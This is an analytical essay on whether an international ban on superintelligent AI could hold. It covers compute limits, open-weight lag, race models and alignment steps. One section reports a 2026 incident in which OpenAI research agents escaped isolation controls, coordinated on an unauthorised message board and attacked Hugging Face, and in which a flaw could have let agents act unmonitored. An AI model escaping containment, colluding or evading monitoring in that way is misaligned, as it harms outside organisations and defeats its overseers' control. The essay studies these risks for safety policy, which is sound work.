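From then on, a developer could build superintelligent AI without exceeding the limit. The signatories could lower the limit each year, but that would soon become impractical. If it had to fall by a factor of six each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would drop to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ after five years. A single H100 can do that much computation in a day and a half, so the signatories would have to supervise individual chips as well as data centres.

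### Trailing a frontier and reaching a threshold

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the easiest way for new actors to acquire advanced AI. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

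In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute also points out that developers cannot withdraw weights once they have released them, and that users can remove the safeguards. A ban would therefore leave every open-weight model released before it in circulation.

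Other evidence points to a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

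Followers need less computation than the leaders did. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of a more speculative figure for GPT-5. If the computation needed to match Kimi K2.5 fell by a further factor of six over the next year, someone could do it just within MIRI's proposed limit.

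But these developers are following a leader, so they know the goal is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can train their own models on the output of better ones. This last technique is called distillation. In an early example cited in Epoch AI's newsletter, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the computation.

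A halt would take away much of this advantage. Followers would soon catch up with the frontier, because it would have stopped moving, but to build superintelligent AI they would have to go beyond it, with no better model to learn from and nobody's success to copy. Suppose the leader is two years from superintelligent AI at today's pace and an open-weight developer is four months further back. If secret work during a halt proceeds at a third of that pace, the leader needs six years and the follower seven. A ban therefore need not fail after four months, but stopping the leader alone would gain little, because followers would start the ban almost as close to superintelligent AI as the leader.

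The same distinction affects which estimate of algorithmic progress to use. MIRI's figure is for catching up, and its author warns that progress at the frontier may be slower. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, the frontier rate is the relevant one for a ban. If a company built one and then agreed to lock it away, rivals would at least know it could be done, and a leak of the methods or weights would let them catch up much faster. A ban is therefore easier to keep if it begins before anyone succeeds.

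### Slowing the growth

Restricting computation may also slow the improvement of algorithms. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the measured progress since the LSTM came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also finds evidence that some advances show their full value only in large training runs. If that is typical, researchers under a cap would have trouble finding such improvements, and defectors with small clusters would gain less from them. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments on the transformer stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the analysis extrapolated to 10²³.

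Research consumes a lot of computing power too. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. A ban that rationed chips would therefore slow researchers down even if it didn't forbid work on algorithms.

Data may be harder to restrict. The newsletter attributes most recent progress to better training data, and notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests because its data was carefully selected and cleaned. Small teams can do much of this work, and if a treaty kept existing models available, they could also keep using those models to generate training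 data.

Limits on chip production would address a different source of growth. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues and algorithms improve six-fold a year, the number of systems of a given ability that the world's chips could train will rise about 20-fold a year, or roughly 7,800-fold over three years. Ending chip production would reduce this growth to six-fold a year, or 216-fold over three years. If research restrictions also halved the speed of algorithmic progress, so that a six-fold improvement took two years instead of one, growth would fall to about 2.4-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over three years. Controls on production and research could therefore slow growth greatly, but ending production would not remove the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that already exist.

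The number of capable actors may grow much more slowly than these figures, since most people who could afford to build superintelligent AI would be unwilling or unable to organise such a project. But even slower growth is enough to ruin a long ban. The table starts with five actors, each with a d of 1%, and counts one actor-year for each year that an actor could defect.

| Number of actors | Actor-years over ten years | Chance that the ban lasts ten years |
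|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5 | 50 | 61% |
| Doubles every ten years | 70 | 50% |
| Doubles every four years | 123 | 29% |
| Doubles every two years | 374 | 2% |

In the last row, the number of actors doubles every two years, from 5 in the first year to 7 in the second, 10 in the third and 113 in the tenth. This is not an extreme assumption, because if the computation needed falls by a factor of six a year, it falls to a thirty-sixth over the same two years.

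More than half of the 374 actor-years come in the last two years. The ban has a 57% chance of surviving its first five years, compared with 78% if the number of actors stays at five, so growth lowers a short ban's chance of survival much less than a long one's. The newcomers might be easier to stop than the original five. If enforcement stopped 90% of the newcomers' attempts but none by the original five, the ban would have a 44% chance of lasting the decade. To last indefinitely, a ban would have to slow the growth in actors or keep improving enforcement to match it.

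### Honest mistakes

Having more actors also raises the chance that at least one well-meaning actor will wrongly decide that building superintelligence is safe, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that building superintelligent AI would do more harm than good, but each actor estimates its value with some independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below the break-even point, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the project is worthwhile. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With 20 actors whose judgement is just as good, it is 97%.

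Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder is the one who valued the item most highly, and so has probably paid too much. A bidder who knows this will bid less than his own estimate, and an actor that knows about the unilateralist's curse can likewise demand a margin of safety. To bring the group's risk back down to 16%, each of five actors would have to hold back unless its estimate was at least 0.8 standard deviations above the break-even point. With 20 actors, the margin would have to be 1.4 standard deviations.

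Voluntary restraint works only if every actor practises it, and an actor confident in its own safety work may see no need for it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. A ban amounts to an enforced version of that principle.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle has a poor historical record, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. People who acted against the opinion of their time have often done a lot of good. That is a reasonable objection to conformity in general. In most of those cases, though, society could have recovered if the dissenter had been wrong, whereas it might not recover from a superintelligent system that escaped control.

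If all the actors relied on the same safety test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would be 16% however many of them there were. States can also lower the risk by reducing the number of separate decisions. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead by mistake is 83% if ten companies each decide for themselves, but 29% if two governments decide for them.

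## What a successful leading developer must still do

The leading developer must build an aligned system, obtain good evidence that it is aligned, deploy it safely, and then keep later, less carefully built systems from causing a catastrophe. People who prefer alignment to a ban often argue that one success is enough, but that success requires at least these four steps. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the steps before it had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be about 41%.

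| Step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| Build an aligned system | 80% |
| Obtain good evidence that it is aligned | 64% |
| Deploy it safely | 51% |
| Keep later systems from causing a catastrophe | 41% |

A developer with an 80% chance of success at each of the four steps is still more likely to fail than to succeed overall. Making one step certain would raise its overall chance only to 51%, and reaching 80% overall would require about 95% at each step. In the earlier examples, the first mover had a 40% chance of building a safe system. If that figure covers only the first step and the other three have an 80% chance each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 20%.

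The 41% excludes cases where a developer deploys a system without good evidence that it is aligned and, by luck, it is. A developer willing to do that would have deployed a misaligned system just as readily.

Good evidence of alignment is hard to get because a misaligned system might behave well during testing. Suppose 80% of the systems a developer might build are aligned, and its tests pass 95% of the aligned ones and 40% of the misaligned ones. Testing would then only halve the chance that a system is misaligned, from 20% to about 10% among those that pass. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security and lead people to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. They recommend bringing in outside auditors and keeping the ability to change or withdraw a system after its release.

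The tests may not apply to the system the public gets. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, complains that companies sometimes let outside testers examine a model and then change it before release in ways nobody can verify. He wants companies to keep cryptographically secured records of which version the testers saw and what happened to it afterwards.

The steps may also overlap. Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, expects AI to improve continuously and unevenly, with no single moment when a developer has clearly succeeded. He doubts there will be a gap between building an AI that can do expert alignment research and deploying powerful AI widely. If he is right, a leader could not finish the first two steps before starting the third, because its systems would already be in use across the economy.

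### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues argue that partial progress on alignment can fail to make the world safer if it leaves a system in what they call the "dangerous valley". A system in the valley is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it, but too dangerous for deployment to benefit society. The valley exists because the developer gets much of the profit but bears only a small part of the harm.

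Suppose a developer gains 10 by deploying its system and loses 50 if deployment causes a catastrophe. The whole world, including the developer, gains 30 from deployment and loses 10,000 in a catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | World's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | −2,970 |
| 5% | 7.5 | −470 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 20 |

At a risk of 30%, the developer keeps the system locked away and nobody gets hurt. Better alignment methods then cut the risk to 5%, so the developer releases the system, and the world is worse off than when it was too dangerous to release. In this example, the developer profits from release once the risk falls below 20%, but the world benefits only once it falls below 0.3%. The valley is the range between these two thresholds.

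A system can also become useful before it becomes safe. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained to be as helpful as possible and only later trained to be harmless. A tester of the earlier version reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however terrible. When he pretended to be an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version, but a company under more pressure might be tempted to release something similar, since many customers would find it useful.

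Guest and colleagues propose licensing, so that a regulator could block deployments riskier than society will accept. They also want to limit how many actors can deploy dangerous systems on their own authority, for instance by protecting model weights from theft. Fines would help less. A fine that raised the developer's loss from 50 to 1,000 would make it wait until the risk fell to 1%, but after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to collect it. A regulator therefore needs to act before deployment, with evidence good enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.1% risk.

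Competition makes the valley harder to avoid, because holding back achieves little if a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system anyway.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence about safe deployment. The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, when they got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

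About 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking test. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the trouble came from one research model, so a single flaw in training could affect hundreds of agents at once.

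The harm came before any public release of that model, so "deployment" in the chain of steps has to include testing a system and running it inside the company. Developers cannot learn whether a system is aligned without running it, so they must be able to contain it before they know how dangerous it is.

OpenAI also had time to notice the problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. The company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better containment might have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have been willing to attempt it.

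*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers learned from a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Investigators with this kind of access can correct a company's account of itself, but they depend on the company to let them in.

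OpenAI's response is more encouraging. By late August it had slowed its frontier development while it improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). After another research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models. It used teams of AI agents to search for weaknesses in its defences, fixed the ones they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

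The slowdown and the pause show that a containment failure can change a leading company's plans. But the pause lasted less than a month, and a developer whose system was in the dangerous valley might have to wait for years. Scher points out that AI companies rely on investors who expect large future profits, which makes a long pause hard to afford. He suggests that a company prepare by earning more of its revenue from products with little risk of catastrophe, such as cheap, weak models.

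The first repairs did not solve the problem either. The September incident came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI replied that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

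These events are not enough to estimate the probability that superintelligent AI would be deployed safely, because they involve one company over a few months and the world could recover from the damage. But they make it hard to take safe deployment for granted. One of the richest developers in the world twice failed to contain systems that were far from superintelligent, the second time when it was already on guard.

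### The urn and the good apple

A leader that gets this far still has to deal with other developers' systems. It could share its method so that others adopt it, use its system to defend the world, or stop others from building. If each had an independent 40% chance of being enough on its own, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would work, close to the 80% in the example.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar started a useful debate about this step by asking whether Western countries should merge their advanced AI projects into one. They were very uncertain, but their best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Scher objected that they had missed an important argument for having fewer projects. He used Bostrom's comparison of inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one capable of destroying civilisation.

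In Scher's version, the urn contains possible AI systems, some aligned and some misaligned, and each project draws one. He thinks a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good, because attack is easier than defence. He doubts an aligned system would help much if somebody else built a misaligned one three months later. If each draw has a 5% chance of being misaligned, six projects have a 26% chance of producing at least one misaligned system.

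Racing makes this danger worse, but six unhurried projects would still make six draws. Scher also distinguishes his argument from the unilateralist's curse, where the danger comes from differences in what actors believe. Six projects with identical beliefs would still take the same risk six times. He would prefer a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and don't draw again until that research has made a bad draw very unlikely.

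Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She was more worried about a single misaligned system with no equal than about misaligned systems that existed alongside powerful aligned ones. Davidson went further and suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible developer could find a solution to alignment and share it. It could also produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to AI systems that seek power, or show that a company can develop AI safely and still make money.

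Scher accepted that this was plausible. He estimated that the shared solution, if achieved, would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for the evidence and 20% for the good practices. His main doubts are whether a company would share a solution and what would follow if it did.

A simple model shows where the two sides part. Let p be the chance that any one project produces an aligned system, and let c be the chance that the aligned systems, if there are any, stop a given misaligned one from causing a catastrophe. With n independent projects, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

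(p + (1 − p)c)ⁿ − ((1 − p)c)ⁿ

The first term covers every case where each project is either aligned or contained. The second subtracts the case where all the projects are misaligned, since no aligned project then exists to contain them. The formula gives the best-shot rule when c is 100% and the weakest-link rule when c is 0. The table uses a p of 40%, as in the earlier examples. It ignores the order in which projects finish, which matters a great deal under the first-mover rule.

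| Chance of containing a misaligned system (c) | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 6 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 64% | 78% | 95% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 40% | 54% | 57% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 32% | 12% |
| 0% | 40% | 16% | 6% | 0.4% |

Every extra project helps if containment always works, as in Davidson's apple, and hurts if it never works, as in Scher's urn. If it works only sometimes, a few projects can be better than one or many. Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six, which matches the pattern in the row for 80%.

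A second project that is as able as the first breaks even when containment works half the time (a c of 50%), whatever the value of p. It changes the outcome only if exactly one of the two is aligned. It helps if the first is misaligned and the second contains it, and it hurts if the first is aligned but cannot contain the second. Either project is equally likely to be the aligned one, so the second helps more often than it hurts if c is above 50%.

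The disagreement is therefore mostly about c, which depends on the offence-defence balance. Davidson suggested that this balance shifts as AI gets stronger. He thought a good system would outweigh a bad one by a large margin at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years. Once AI is superhuman, this could easily reverse, in his view, because an AI might then be able to design weapons that could end the world. Scher disagreed with this overall view, but the two are closest on superintelligent AI, which is the case that matters here. Even Davidson considers it quite possible that one bad superintelligent system would outweigh a good one.

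### Sharing the method

If every later developer adopted the leader's alignment method, there would be fewer misaligned systems to contain. Whether they adopt it depends largely on the alignment tax. Suppose the method cuts the risk of catastrophe from a developer's system from 10% to 1%. If the developer would lose 50 in a catastrophe, as in the dangerous-valley example, the method is worth 4.5 to it. If the world would lose 10,000, the method is worth 900 to the world. A self-interested developer will accept a tax of 3 but refuse a tax of 10, even though the method is worth 90 times that much to the world.

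The tax may be low, or even negative, where alignment work also improves the product. Barak expects companies to spend more on alignment because he thinks it will be crucial to how useful AI systems are. One critic of his essay replied that a misaligned system might be very useful, or seem so, until it was too late. On this view, careful companies will also fall behind because they move more slowly and sacrifice some performance.

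Customers could give developers more incentive to adopt alignment methods by refusing to buy misaligned systems. Davidson thought customers would have a selfish reason to do this, since nobody wants an assistant that might one day rob them. Scher was doubtful, because the most dangerous systems may behave well enough in everyday use that customers never notice anything wrong. He had also seen companies release models that blatantly lied, and people, himself included, use them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumer pressure.

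The leader must also be willing to give its method away. Scher notes that this would mean handing valuable intellectual property to competitors, and he has seen little sharing of safety research that bears directly on products. Even then, others would have to believe that the method works. Scher guesses that fewer than 500 people, and possibly nobody, could check the technical argument. Davidson replies that most people already rely on a few experts to judge whether something is safe, and that an AI safety institute or a regulator could check it.

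Adoption of a safer method can be slow even when the evidence is public and the method's drawbacks are small. Barak gives the example of MD5, an algorithm for checking whether a file has been altered. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the leading developer must get its alignment method to nearly every other developer. If each of four later developers has a 90% chance of adopting the method properly, there is a 66% chance that all four do. With 19 later developers, the chance that all do is 14%. A law that made the method compulsory could greatly raise these chances.

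Even if every developer adopted a shared alignment method, people could still use aligned systems to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", the principal being whoever the system is aligned with. The method could prevent an accident at a terrorist's laboratory, for example, but also make the terrorist's AI more obedient. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power of superintelligent AI and how much easier it would make it to develop dangerous technologies, whether or not anyone loses control of the AI. He therefore worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

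### Defending against other systems

If some developers refuse the method or misuse it, aligned systems might still protect people from the results. Barak, who makes the best-developed case for this, argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present arsenal, North Korea could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak accepts that a superintelligent system bent on destroying humanity would succeed if it were the only one. If there are many superintelligent systems, he thinks people can survive as long as those working for defence dominate those working for attack.

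Barak treats intelligence, to a first approximation, as something that computing power can produce, so attackers and defenders can be compared by how much computing power they have. If defenders need r units to offset each unit that attackers have, they need at least r/(1 + r) of all the computing power used for attack and defence. That share is 50% if r is 1, 91% if r is 10, and 99% if r is 100.

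Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using slightly less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers Epoch counted. If both companies used all their computing power, OpenAI alone could hold off a misaligned system of SpaceXAI's size only if r were below 3. A leader would therefore probably need allies, or a large advantage in how well it used its chips.

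Barak gives several reasons to think that r is not enormous. Very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Attackers also do not always lack intelligence. He thinks more intelligence would have helped defenders before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that better calculation might have dissuaded the attackers, because such attacks often failed to advance their aims. He also expects aligned systems to discover dangerous technologies first, which would leave time to prepare. In an emergency, governments could impose severe restrictions, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

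Scher replies that superintelligent AI might compress a century of technological progress into about five years. Many lethal technologies would then arrive close together, and aligned systems would need a defence against each in time. With ten such technologies and a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 60%. One good defender might be enough, which would make defence a best-shot effort across developers, but that defender would face a weakest-link problem across threats, because failing to stop one might be fatal.

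Scher allows that defence may be possible in principle, but defenders need enough intelligence and resources before the threat arrives. Defence against asteroids is possible, for example, but people in 1825 could have done nothing about an approaching one. Scher also gives reasons to think attackers have the advantage. People die easily and permanently, and an AI might gain control by threatening a small number of them instead of killing everyone. Terrorists and assassins often succeed, and engineered diseases and autonomous weapons seem to him to favour attack. He describes these as intuitions and accepts that killing all of humanity with current technology would be hard.

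The sharpest disagreement was about biology. Barak thought that 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 working on attack. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, suspected that attackers' advantage could be well over a hundredfold for some engineered organisms. Barak said he was no expert on biology, and neither man claimed to have measured the ratio. Nobody knows r for technologies that do not exist yet, so a plan that depends on defence relies on r being low for all of them.

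Defence also requires cooperation from the people it protects. While testing its own safeguards in autumn 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but nobody had released a new version. An aligned system could find thousands of such flaws, but people would still be exposed until somebody distributed and installed the fixes.

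### Stopping others from building

The defences that Scher thinks would work look much like central control of AI development. His examples are destroying advanced computing infrastructure, controlling who uses it and for what, and a global treaty against building advanced AI. All of these stop others from building advanced AI, so a leader that relied on them would be enforcing a ban after building its own system. Writers on AI safety call the most drastic version a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned system intervenes to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one.

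The formula for a ban's survival applies again, with the leader exempt. Suppose there are 19 other actors, each with d still at 1%. If the aligned system helps enforcement stop 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the ban's chance of lasting ten years rises from 83% to 98%. This is the best argument for waiting to enforce a ban until after alignment succeeds, since a superintelligent inspector could presumably find hidden data centres and interpret ambiguous evidence much better than people can.

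A late ban would have disadvantages beyond the help that rivals would get from knowing that superintelligent AI is possible. Rivals would have a strong objection to the terms, because one actor would keep a technology that everyone else was forbidden to build. A state that expected to be denied the technology might try to sabotage the leader's project before it was finished. The ban would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the exempt system, which is the danger that made Davidson and Hadshar wary of a single project.

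The leader might be unable or unwilling to stop other developers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues in one section that the first artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) probably won't perform a pivotal act. One reader called this the weakest part of the essay. He expected slow progress, with many similar systems in different hands, so that the first one's actions would matter much less. If he is right, the leader may lack the power to stop the others. Another reader doubted that attackers would have as large an advantage as the essay supposed, in which case the leader may not need to stop them.

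If sharing, defence and enforcement all fail, every later developer has to succeed as well, and alignment becomes a weakest-link effort. In the opening example, the leader had a 51% chance of building an aligned system, knowing that it was aligned and deploying it safely. If four later developers must each do the same with the same odds, the chance that all five succeed is 3.5%. If the leader's methods raise the later developers' chances at each of these three steps from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises to 14%. If only one other developer is allowed to build, the chance is 26% even without that help.

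## How the length of the lead changes the odds of alignment

A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can stop making its system more capable and work on safety for up to a year without losing first place, even if the rival doesn't pause. If it needs longer, it must either go ahead with a system that may not be safe or let the rival overtake it.

Nobody knows how much time the safety work would take. Suppose it could take from one month to ten years, with every doubling equally likely, so that one to two months is as likely as five to ten years. The table shows the chance that a lead is long enough to finish the work.

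| Lead | Chance that it is long enough |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 10% |
| 3 months | 23% |
| 7 months | 41% |
| 1 year | 52% |
| 3 years | 75% |
| 10 years | 100% |

In this invented example, each doubling of the lead adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of alignment. An extra month therefore helps a developer with a one-month lead far more than one with a five-year lead.

A developer can use up its lead only once, so the timing matters. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, addressed this in a roadmap that accompanies its scenario *AI 2040*. The roadmap considers a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary by another writer, such a company should normally keep improving its system until it can take over AI research and safety work, then pause and use up most of its lead.

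The reason for waiting is that more capable AI can speed up safety research more. Suppose a company can pause for eight months. The pause achieves 16 months' worth of safety research if the company pauses early, when AI doubles the pace, and 80 months' worth if it waits until AI multiplies the pace by ten. But pausing later is riskier, because the company has to control a more dangerous system during the research. The roadmap accepts some of this risk and would keep part of the lead in reserve, since the AI systems that take over the work will need time to design safe successors.

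American companies can sometimes slow down without using up their lead. If Chinese companies advance mainly by obtaining leaked American models and algorithms, they will slow down when the American companies do. The roadmap suggests that American companies could then slow to the pace China would have kept by itself, and that doing this early would use up almost none of the lead.

A company could also pause for longer than its lead, letting a rival overtake it, put all its resources into safety, and offer the resulting methods to whoever finishes first. According to the roadmap, this is a serious option, but chief executives are unlikely to agree to it. Under the first-mover rule, the company's safety work would then help only if the new leader used it.

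### More rivals, shorter leads

Suppose n developers are trying to build superintelligent AI, each with an average wait of five years. Suppose too that the waits are independent and follow an exponential distribution, which means that a developer's chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has already worked. Each developer then finishes at a rate of 1/5 per year. After the leader finishes, n − 1 developers remain and their rates add up to (n − 1)/5 per year. The average wait for the next one is the reciprocal of that rate:

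average lead = 5/(n − 1) years

The chance that the lead lasts more than t years is e^(−(n − 1)t/5). The first developer to finish takes 5/n years on average, so extra developers also make superintelligent AI arrive sooner.

| Developers | Average wait for the first | Average lead | Chance of a lead over 6 months | Chance of a lead over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 months | 5 years | 90% | 67% |
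| 3 | 20 months | 2.5 years | 82% | 45% |
| 5 | 12 months | 15 months | 67% | 20% |
| 11 | 5.5 months | 6 months | 37% | 2% |

A few very long leads pull the average up. With 11 developers the average lead is six months, but the leader has only a 37% chance of a lead at least that long. If two of five developers merged and the merged company was no faster than either had been, the average lead would rise from 15 months to 20.

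The exponential distribution makes progress look more random than it is. A developer that has worked for four years is usually closer to finishing than one that has just started, and developers with similar chips, methods and staff will tend to finish at similar times. Suppose instead that their finishing times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The average lead is then about seven months with two developers, four with five and three with 11. Going from two developers to 11 roughly halves the lead, whereas under the exponential distribution it would fall by nine-tenths. How similar the rivals are matters more than how many there are, since doubling the standard deviation would double every lead.

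Developers also differ in strength, and eight with little chance of success barely affect the leader. Developers' finishing times also aren't independent. Followers learn from what the leader publishes, hire its staff and may steal its work, which makes real leads shorter than the formula implies.

### How much safety a race allows

A lead helps only if the developer uses it for safety, and rivals also affect that choice. Armstrong and colleagues' paper on AI races models this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

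A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

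Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and call the gap between the top two teams Δ. If the top team chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is about s − Δ if it does this and s(1 − e) if it lets the top team win. The runner-up has no reason to undercut as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the top team sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is higher than 1. With a lead of 0.3, the top team chooses a safety level of 30% against a bitter rival with an e of 1, and 60% if e is ½.

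More teams make the race closer. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1). When μ is 1, the gap is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that do not know even that. The table shows the chance of a disaster in several cases, calculated with their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
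|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | ½ | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | ½ | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. If μ is 5 and e is ½, the risk is 3% with two teams but about 1% with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

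Reducing enmity between teams always either helps or makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims. They also favour encouraging teams to merge.

Their most surprising result is that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When all teams know the race is close, they also know that a small cut in safety could win it. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the case. With two teams, knowing everyone's lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in the example with lower enmity, but raises it from 33% to 42% in the example where skill matters more.

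These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that speed and safety trade off at a fixed rate, and that all the teams dislike each other equally. The model also doesn't represent time, so a lead of 0.3 can't be converted into months. It does show how a leader may end up with less safety than its lead would allow in principle, because a hostile runner-up will accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

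### When a close race is the safer one

In that model, the top team is safest when it is far ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a less simple conclusion by modelling when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or far less capable, avoids risky technology until it catches up. A bitterly hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader will risk cutting corners, and the danger to both states then falls once it catches up.

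An example with invented numbers shows how a close race could be safer. The laggard loses 100 in a catastrophe, and rushing carries a 25% chance of one. Rushing also raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0% to 10% if it is far behind, from 20% to 50% if it is close behind, and from 50% to 65% if it has caught up.

| Laggard's position | Cost to it if the rival wins | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it rushes |
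|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| Close behind | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Level | 60 | 30 | 31 |
| Close behind | 20 | 16 | 30 |

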